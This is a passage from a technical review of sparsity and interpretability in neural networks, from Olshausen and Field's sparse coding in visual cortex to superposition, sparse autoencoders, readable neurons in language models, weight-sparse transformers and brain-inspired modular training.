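These results show that the model can learn from examples held in its memory, and they show the limits of this ability. They don't show whether a person could find the colour substitutions by looking at individual synapses. Auditors from Bielik AI and New York University, who also co-wrote the paper, reproduced the main score without access to the model's weights. The exact update rules and memory dimensions remain proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the search for readable synapses on BDH-CQ.

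## Sparse activity, from visual cortex to language models

In Dragon Hatchling, about one neuron in twenty is active at a time. Kosowski and colleagues link this sparsity to the model's interpretability. Neuroscientists have studied sparse activity for decades, mostly in vision, where they have a detailed theory of what it is for.

### Sparse coding

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, called simple cells, respond to a short edge at a particular position, angle and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that a network's units come to respond to similar edges if the network has to describe photographs accurately while keeping most of its units inactive.

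The network describes an image I as a sum of dictionary elements φ_i, which are small patterns of light and dark, each multiplied by an activity a_i. Leaving out scaling constants, it minimises

E = ½ |I − Σ_i a_i φ_i|² + λ Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including the absolute value of the activity, |a|, and got similar results with all three.

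A dictionary with three elements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), can reproduce an input of (1, 1) exactly in more than one way. The first two elements do it with an activity of 1 each, and the third does it alone with an activity of 1.41. If the penalty is the sum of the activities, it is 2 for the first description and 1.41 for the second, so it favours the description with one element. Squaring the activities before summing them would instead favour several weak activities over one strong one. Both descriptions would then have a penalty of 2, and the exact description with the lowest penalty would use all three elements, with activities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, for a total of 1.

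To find the activities for a given image, the network lets them settle:

da_i/dt = b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − λ S′(a_i)

Here b_i measures how well element i matches the image, and C_ij measures how much elements i and j overlap. In the example, the matches are 1, 1 and 1.41. With the penalty |a| and λ = 0.1, all three activities start to rise, the third one fastest. The third element overlaps with the other two, so it suppresses them as its activity grows. By the time its activity settles at 1.31, the other two receive a drive of only 0.07, which is less than the penalty of 0.1, and their activities have fallen back to zero. The reconstruction is (0.93, 0.93) instead of (1, 1) because the penalty also shrinks the activity that survives.

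Once the activities have settled, the dictionary changes:

Δφ_i ∝ a_i (I − Î)

where Î is the reconstruction. Only active elements change, and each moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed. The update is an activity times an error, as in predictive coding. Olshausen and Field point out that a network could run both steps locally, but this is local only in a generous sense, since the inhibition between two units has to match the overlap of their elements. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* presents a later network that uses only signals available at each synapse and still learns the varied receptive fields of V1.

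Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the elements had become small edge-like patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale. Principal components of the same kind of image instead spread across the whole patch. The learned elements matched real neurons well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The theory also left out cells that prefer one direction of movement, and the more complicated responses of later visual areas.

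The result depends on the photographs as well as on the penalty. When Olshausen and Field trained the network on artificial images made of a few bright pixels, it learned single pixels. When they trained it on images made of a few gratings, it learned gratings. Sparse coding can recover the parts that make up a set of images if each image contains only a few of them. Whether text is made of such parts is a separate question that matters for the rest of this report.

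### Measurements in visual cortex

The theory predicts that few V1 neurons will respond to any one natural image. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested this in awake monkeys with a microscope that detects calcium signals from many individual neurons at once. On average, only about 0.5% of the neurons responded strongly to a given image. Older methods probably underestimated sparseness, because recordings from one cell at a time favoured highly responsive cells, as Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) note in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*.

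*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* argues the opposite, that visual neurons are "distributed rather than strongly sparse". It cites evidence that some V1 cells respond to a large share of natural images, and that sparseness doesn't increase between V1 and V4, a later visual area. Even in the monkeys of Tang and colleagues, sparseness looks less extreme on another measure. Their lifetime sparseness averaged 0.49 in one animal and 0.41 in the other, according to *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*. The usual index runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every image, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

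Much of this disagreement may come from how researchers treat weak responses. Suppose that a neuron's responses to 1,000 images follow an exponential distribution, roughly the shape that *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports from earlier recordings. The neuron's lifetime sparseness, which takes all its responses into account, is then about 0.5, a moderate value. But its strongest response is about 7.5 times its average, and only about 2.4% of the images produce at least half of that strongest response, so a researcher who counts only strong responses would call the neuron very sparse.

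How sparsely V1 responds also depends on viewing conditions. Its responses are sparser when an image fills more of the visual field, an effect that *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* attributes to inhibitory connections. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* leaves open whether this inhibition arises within the cortex. V1 responses are also sparser in animals that explore an image with their eyes than in animals that see it flashed on a screen.

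*Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* reports that direct tests found either no increase in the sparseness of activity as animals mature, or even a decrease. One might expect an increase if the cortex learns a sparse code from experience. However, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* shows that networks designed to learn sparse codes can also become less sparse as they learn, although activity in Olshausen and Field's own network became sparser. The theory is therefore compatible with either trend, so the developmental evidence does little to support or undermine it.

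### Sparse neurons can still mix concepts

"Sparse" can mean that few neurons are active on each input (population sparseness) or that each neuron is active on few inputs (lifetime sparseness). *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* measured both in mouse V1, by recording how many cells responded to each of 200 images and how many of the images activated each cell. Neither measurement shows whether a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one concept. Researchers can only establish that by working out what the inputs that activate it have in common.

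A network can be very sparse in both senses without a single monosemantic neuron. If each concept activates a different pair of neurons in a network of 100, the network can represent 4,950 concepts, one for each possible pair. Each concept activates 2% of the neurons, and if the concepts are equally common, each neuron is active on 2% of inputs. But each neuron belongs to 99 pairs, so it responds to 99 concepts, which may be as unrelated as violins and tax returns. Its activity alone is therefore weak evidence of which one is present.

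A monosemantic neuron does not have to be sparse either. A neuron that is active whenever a text is in English has one clear meaning, but it would be active much of the time in a typical collection of web pages.

### Superposition

The code with pairs of neurons is a simple case of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. More generally, each feature is a pattern of activity over many neurons, or a direction in the space of possible activities. In a network of n neurons, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles.

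Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses a toy case in which two neurons represent five features, each as a direction in their combined activity. If the directions are spaced evenly around a circle, they are 72 degrees apart. The next layer checks for a feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction. When only one feature is present, the result is 1 in its own direction, 0.31 in each of the two neighbouring directions and negative in the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature.

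The scheme fails when two features that aren't neighbours appear together. Each then gives a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, below the threshold, so the network misses both. The feature whose direction lies between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network detects it even though it is absent.

Such errors are rare if features rarely occur together, so a network that has to represent many rare features has the most to gain from superposition. This is a problem for the hope that sparsity will make neurons readable, because a network can mix features with few errors when they are sparse in the data.

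The same sparsity could help researchers undo the mixing. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) draws on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that shows when a sparse signal can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has components. If only a few features are active at once, researchers may be able to identify them from the mixed activity. However, researchers don't know a language model's features in advance, so they also have to learn the dictionary of features.

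### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from the activity x of a trained model. An encoder computes the feature activities f, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary elements, the columns of D:

f = (W x + b)⁺

x̂ = D f

Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i. This is almost Olshausen and Field's objective, applied to activity patterns instead of photographs. The main difference is that the encoder computes all the features in one pass rather than refining them over repeated steps.

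This shortcut can leave too many features active, which makes the reconstruction too large. Suppose the encoder's weights are the same three elements as in the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.1. For the input (1, 1), the encoder produces activities of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.31, because nothing suppresses the first two. The reconstruction is then (1.83, 1.83), nearly twice the input. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k most active features. With k = 1, it would keep the third element at 1.41 and reconstruct the input exactly, but researchers have to guess how many features an input contains to set k.

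An autoencoder of this kind leaves the model unchanged, so it can't harm the model's performance. But it may describe the activity in terms that the model doesn't use.

Researchers do not agree on how to check whether a feature responds to a single concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) examined a common score for features of image models. A second network turns each image that activates a feature into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar these lists are. The scores depended on which second network was used. CLIP gives even unrelated images an average similarity of 0.52, while DINOv3 gives them 0.07, and features scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. In one case, a feature that responded to animals, textures, boats and food scored higher than one that responded to islands and musical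 instruments.

Filus and Pokuciński propose comparing images by how many active features they share, which requires no outside judge. The method would penalise a feature that represents a concept like "red", which has one meaning but appears in very different images. They also didn't test it on models trained only on text.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features with the neurons of two language models. They measured how much the activity of each feature or neuron differs between concepts, and found that the features separated concepts better. This is evidence that sparse autoencoders partly do what researchers built them to do, though a feature that separates the concepts in a test set can still respond to other things outside it.

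Practical results have been more disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024 and 2025, different teams had produced different dictionaries for the same model, and features that looked precise had turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any text with a mood of awe, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. For tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Labels for the features of untrained networks can also score well, possibly because text itself has sparse structure that random weights largely preserve.

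Some newer methods use groups of the model's own neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes each pattern of feed-forward activity as a sum of neuron groups, where the amount of each group is zero or positive. Two groups can still partly cancel, because the neuron weights inside a group may be negative. The features for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, with a few more neurons to distinguish one day from another. The method did better than existing unsupervised methods and a strong supervised one.

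Arora and colleagues went further and built circuits from single neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step of identifying the state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activity. Because these circuits were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, the argument for learning a separate dictionary is weaker than it looked in 2023.

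### Building sparsity into the model

Another approach is to make the language model itself sparse during training. A top-k layer keeps its k most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. A thresholded layer zeroes any neuron below a certain level. The simplest case is the common rule of setting negative sums to zero.

The softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Anthropic tested in 2022, works more gradually. It multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, so strong inputs suppress weak ones. In a layer of eight neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, the strong one keeps 89% of its value. If four neurons have inputs of 2 instead, the pattern is equally strong overall, but each keeps only 22%. Because concentrated patterns keep much more of their value than distributed ones, training favors giving important features their own neurons.

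This made more neurons readable, but the model could still pass distributed patterns to later layers. A normalisation step after SoLU rescales the layer's activity to a standard size, which restores a distributed pattern to nearly its full strength when no concentrated pattern is present. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* notes that the method makes some features easier to study but may make others harder to find.

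Even strict sparsity with no such loophole doesn't remove the incentive to mix meanings in one neuron. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, exactly one of which may be active at a time, and handles 200 equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If 99 neurons take one context each, the last neuron covers the remaining 101, and the average prediction loss is 0.505 × ln 101, or 2.33. If every neuron takes two contexts, two tokens are equally likely each time, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training will therefore favour neurons with two meanings, although each is active on only 1% of inputs.

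Localist models deal with this by specifying what each unit should represent. *AILA*, which can be adjusted between localist and distributed coding, mainly tests how far attention concentrates on the parts of a text that its designers specified. From these tests a reader can learn which words the model used, but not what its feed-forward neurons represent. A fully localist language model would also require someone to list the concepts in advance, and a large model learns far more concepts than anyone has listed.

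### Non-negative activity and energy

Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2023), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved that these two constraints together can push each neuron to represent a single factor.

For example, a text's formality, x, and positivity, y, might vary independently, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron's activity can't be negative, so if one neuron represents x and another represents y, each needs a constant baseline of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero. The average squared activity of each neuron is then 1/3 + 1, for a total of about 2.67.

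If one neuron instead represents (x + y)/√2 and the other (x − y)/√2, they carry the same information, but each value can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41. The total energy rises to 4.67. If activity could be negative, neither arrangement would need a baseline and both would use 0.67, so minimising energy alone can't separate the factors. A squared penalty even favoured spreading the activity in the example with (1, 1).

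Limits on activity favor one set of features over rotated versions of it. Predictive coding and backpropagation lack this preference in a linear network, where rotating the features leaves the loss unchanged. Because the preference doesn't come from the learning rule, an engineer can add it to a network trained with backpropagation.

The proof has assumptions that a language model may not meet. Later layers must be able to read the factors off linearly, and there must be enough neurons to give each factor its own, whereas in superposition there are more factors than neurons. The factors must also vary independently. If x and y never took extreme values together, so that |x| + |y| never exceeded 1, the mixed neurons would need a baseline of only 0.71, while the separate ones would still need 1, and mixing would be more efficient. Concepts in text are often related in this way. For example,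 a text about cricket is rarely also about enzymes.

The feed-forward layers of many current language models multiply two signals, a gate and an input, so a neuron's activity can be positive or negative. Cammarata therefore counts strong positive and strong negative activity separately, calling each a pole of the neuron.

### Ordinary neurons

Cammarata's essay also challenges superposition as the explanation for why neurons seem to mix concepts. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had taken this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activity.

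Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of meanings come from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call this neuron polysemantic.

The example with 200 contexts helps show how both accounts could be right. Every context in it had a different next token, so all pairings were equally good. In real text, some contexts have similar continuations, and a neuron that must respond to two contexts does less harm if their continuations are similar. Pressure to share neurons can then produce broad concepts instead of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata reports something close to this in versions of the image model that differed 300-fold in size. The smaller versions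 had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

The same work suggests that a network can be readable without special constraints or imitation of the brain. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% were, although the model's size and training data stayed the same.

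Cammarata's figure of roughly 90% for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, where about 7% of the poles have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against reading the 90% figure as an increase from the 1.7% reported in 2023, because the two studies used different tools, models and standards.

Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activity, to the model's running state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

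Other studies find more meanings per neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most important for a concept also respond to other concepts, though different concepts tend to produce different strengths of activity. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks descriptions of a neuron into separate conditions and groups them by meaning. Before its refinement step, it found about five groups per neuron in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of which Shone and Dunlap also studied. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a neuron can respond to five kinds of text and add much the same thing to the output each time. But predicting when the neuron will be active still requires all five descriptions.

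### How sparse ordinary models already are

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the weak activity of neurons matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's computation or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

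A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. With a starting loss of 2, it would raise perplexity by about 6%. The 92.2% figure also leaves out a block of neurons that is active on every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when these are included, or 12% if all the neurons compete for the same places.

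inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In all four model families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rises about twentyfold, to 286,000. Even if 90% of these had one clear function, nearly 29,000 would not, and they could all affect the same token.

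Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might do something harmful in combination with a neuron for socks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in situations its developers haven't seen. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

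Readable neurons are already useful despite this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training.

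These findings weaken the case for using brain-like sparsity to make neurons readable, since large models seem to develop mostly readable neurons without it. There is a stronger case for using it to limit how much a person has to read. In an ordinary model, each weak activation matters little and is hard to describe, but it is never exactly zero. A top-k layer sets weak activations to exactly zero, so researchers can safely ignore them. Dragon Hatchling's 5% is well below what any Gemma 3 model needs, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because Gemma's allow for some loss of performance.

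To test whether this helps, researchers could train two transformers to the same loss, limiting the number of active neurons in only one, and then count the neurons per token that still lack a description that works on new text. The limit would have to be high, because with too few active neurons the model would again do better by using each one for several purposes.

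## Sparse and short connections

Limiting how many neurons are active reduces what a person has to read for each token, but leaves the connections between neurons as dense as before. Connections in the brain are sparse. By Kosowski and colleagues' figures for the human brain, a neuron has about 1,250 synapses on average. Even if each synapse led to a different partner, the neuron would contact only about one in 64 million of the others. Cortical neurons have more synapses than average, but one with 10,000 partners would still reach only one in eight million.

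Connections in cortex are sparse and mostly short partly because long axons use energy and space. They also delay signals, as Liu and colleagues point out. Artificial neurons have no location, so an ordinary network doesn't have these constraints. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual training penalties.

A designer can borrow two constraints from cortex by limiting the number of connections and their length. Researchers have tried limiting the number of connections in small language models, but they have tested limits on length mostly in far smaller networks.

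### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, including many that do nothing useful. Features in superposition have to share weights as well as neurons. This sharing produces unwanted weights between features, which a paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, calls interference weights. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, which suggests a relationship that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

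Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.80, 0.03, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. If the next step changes the weights to 0.79, 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01, the method keeps the first and third and sets the others to zero. A removed connection can return because the optimiser still computes a gradient for every weight.

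The model starts out dense and gradually loses most of its connections, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left. Most of the models have eight layers and a context length of 256 tokens, and they were trained on Python code generated by larger models.

Gao and colleagues also allow only a quarter of the activities at each point in the model to be nonzero. Some sparsity of activity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size, so their results don't come from sparse weights alone. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, obtained readable neurons from sparse activity without sparse weights, and compared them with those of a dense model that had the same loss.

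### Finding the circuit

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To search for the smallest circuit for each task, they learn a number for every node and keep the node only if its number is positive. They train these numbers to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node kept. Keeping or removing a node is an on-off switch with no useful slope, so backpropagation uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

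The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. Switching off only the circuit made performance on the task collapse.

The 16-fold figure depends partly on the method used to find circuits in the dense model. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits of ordinary neurons with a different method, so a better search might narrow the gap.

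Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to smaller circuits and better predictions, since the same number of connections can go in more places. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as a challenge.

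### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing quotation marks, described at the start, only has to find one earlier token and copy its type. A more complicated circuit decides whether a list of numbers in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. A flat list needs one, and a list inside another list needs two. The model does this in three steps:

1. Every opening bracket activates a few channels that serve as bracket detectors.
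2. An attention head in layer 2 gives nearly equal weight to all the tokens so far, so it computes the average of the detector over the text. It writes this average to another channel, as a measure of nesting depth.
3. An attention head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. A built-in "sink" absorbs the head's attention unless the query is strong enough, so the head signals "two brackets" only when the average is high.

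Suppose the detector outputs 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But if the nested list continues to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average also falls to 0.1, and the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

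Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Long nested lists made the model choose a single bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list raised the average and made the model choose a double bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Correctly predicting errors on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation is better evidence for it than the size of the circuit.

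The diagram of this circuit shows only seven nodes and four edges, but the channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand, which have another 1,217 connections, and rescaled two activities to compensate. They think this circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task. They are more hopeful about the quotation-mark circuit, which uses nine of the 41 connections its main components have in total.

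### When a small circuit is misleading

A search that rewards small circuits can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

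Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran,", the model had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model would learn this from ordinary stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", required about ten nodes. Switching off the right set of nodes can therefore create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

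In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. In the examples used to search for circuits, one person was always male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by looking up the gender of the first name, or by looking up the second and choosing the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second method. But many of the circuits from 77 successful searches got nearly all of the same-gender cases wrong.

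The model's final normalisation step is part of the explanation. When most nodes are off, the total activity is smaller, so rescaling it to a standard size amplifies what remains. A few nodes that contributed little in the full model can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its original value gave larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another.

Drori set the unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and draws no conclusion about sparse training. But the 16-fold figure comes from a search of this kind, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

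### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They found the places in a text where removing the weight changed the prediction most. A language model then proposed 100 short programs that tried to predict those places, and the best one became the weight's description. As reported earlier, 9.6% of the nonzero weights in one of Drori's sparse models passed the strict test on fresh text, compared with 1.5% in its dense partner.

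Those percentages leave out the weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. The sparse model has lost about 98% of its connections, so for every 1,000 possible connections it has about 20 nonzero weights, of which about two have a reliable description and 18 don't. The dense model has about 15 weights with a reliable description and 985 without. It has more readable weights than the sparse model, but over 50 times as many unexplained ones. Most of the benefit of sparsity here comes from having far fewer weights to explain.

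(The paper's abstract says that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights are interpretable, but the strict rates in its results are 9.6% and 15%. The choice of language model also matters a great deal. It changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.)

A description of a single weight can be more precise than a description of its neuron. One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and they rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A weight that tracked whether the text was inside a quotation would probably fail the test even if its role were simple.

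Removing 98% of the connections normally makes predictions worse, so the sparse model may be easier to read partly because it has learned less.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present their work as brain-inspired. The parallel with cortex is also weaker than the word "sparse" suggests. Each cortical neuron contacts only a tiny share of the others, but that is still thousands of cells. The difficulty of tracing a circuit depends on the number of connections, and a person can manage nine inputs but not thousands.

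### The price, and ways around it

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't think even specially designed chips could make this kind of sparsity as efficient as dense computation.

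In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the approach. One alternative is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" at every attention and feed-forward step that translate each model's activity into the other's. During training, they also started some runs in one model and finished them in the other, penalising any difference between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own.

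They then changed a single channel in the sparse model, which represents the type of quotation mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar change for a task about colons and line breaks had a smaller effect. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that a readable channel can correspond to something in the dense model, but not that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

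Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the finished dense model. They replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This inserts a layer of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and researchers can switch it off individually.

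When Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, the model's loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries of the replacements lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. The 20.6 million excludes the far larger amount of text used to train GPT-2 originally, but someone studying an existing model doesn't need to repeat that training.

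As a control, Yan and colleagues split a dense matrix exactly into two other dense matrices, which creates new units without making connections sparse. Circuits made of these units needed more connections to reproduce the same behaviour, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix. But their sparse version of GPT-2 still has about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, far more than the one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. In the largest model they tested, which has 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix.

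### Brain-inspired modular training

In 2023, two and a half years before the weight-sparse transformers, Liu and colleagues had tried to make connections both few and short. Earlier researchers had evolved tiny networks under a similar cost, but Liu and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent. They place each layer's neurons along a line and add a wiring cost to the prediction loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

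Here w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term applies to the biases. If all distances are equal, this is the standard L1 penalty, which favours sparse connections regardless of their length.

For example, let two neurons sit at positions 0 and 1, with two more at the same positions in the next layer. The layers are 0.5 apart, and the distance is the sideways step plus this gap. If the connections cross, each has a length of 1.5. With weights of 2, the wiring cost is

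2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 6

With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.015 to the loss for each unit of strength in a crossed connection and 0.005 for each unit in a straight one. A connection that reduces the prediction loss by 0.01 per unit of strength is therefore worth keeping if it is straight but not if it is crossed.

Gradient descent can't easily uncross the connections, because it would have to weaken the useful long ones before the short ones could replace them. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the neurons with the strongest connections and swaps each with the neighbour in its layer that would reduce the penalty most. In the example, swapping the two neurons in the second layer makes both connections straight and lowers the penalty to 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, assuming that their outgoing connections go to one neuron halfway between them, so that those lengths stay the same. The network's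 output doesn't change, since each neuron keeps all its weights.

One network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and training split it into two separate parts, one for each formula. The result was less tidy in a small transformer with very few connections, which had to work out the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new point. Several neurons were related to the slope, the most important quantity in the task, but none determined it alone, and the clearest information came from pairs of neurons.

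In the addition network described at the start, accuracy dropped sharply when any one of the three modules was missing. This suggests that each module supplies part of the evidence and that the network finds the answer only by adding the parts together. Liu and colleagues regard the modules as voters, but if each could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still agree after the loss of one, and accuracy would stay high. The network's detailed structure is also specific to one training run. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth gave a noticeably different network, though its overall tree-like shape was similar.

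Liu and colleagues say that performance fell modestly or not at all. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three of their eight tasks, and on handwritten digits it fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, a third more errors. On the other four tasks, the loss rose by factors of about 1.3, 2.5, 8 and 11. The largest increase, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, was on a formula for the distance between two points. It raises the typical error from about 0.01 to 0.04, on answers that range from 0 to 2.8. That is still a good fit for a toy problem, but a language model might lose more performance.

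### Sparsity or distance

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the parts of the method separately. The introduction is about making large language models understandable, but the experiments use a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Nainani looked for circuits that detect straight lines and circuits that detect circles, the latter by comparing digits such as 8 and 3. The program copied the activity of one neuron at a time from the network's response to an 8 into its response to a 3, and kept the neurons that moved the output furthest towards an 8.

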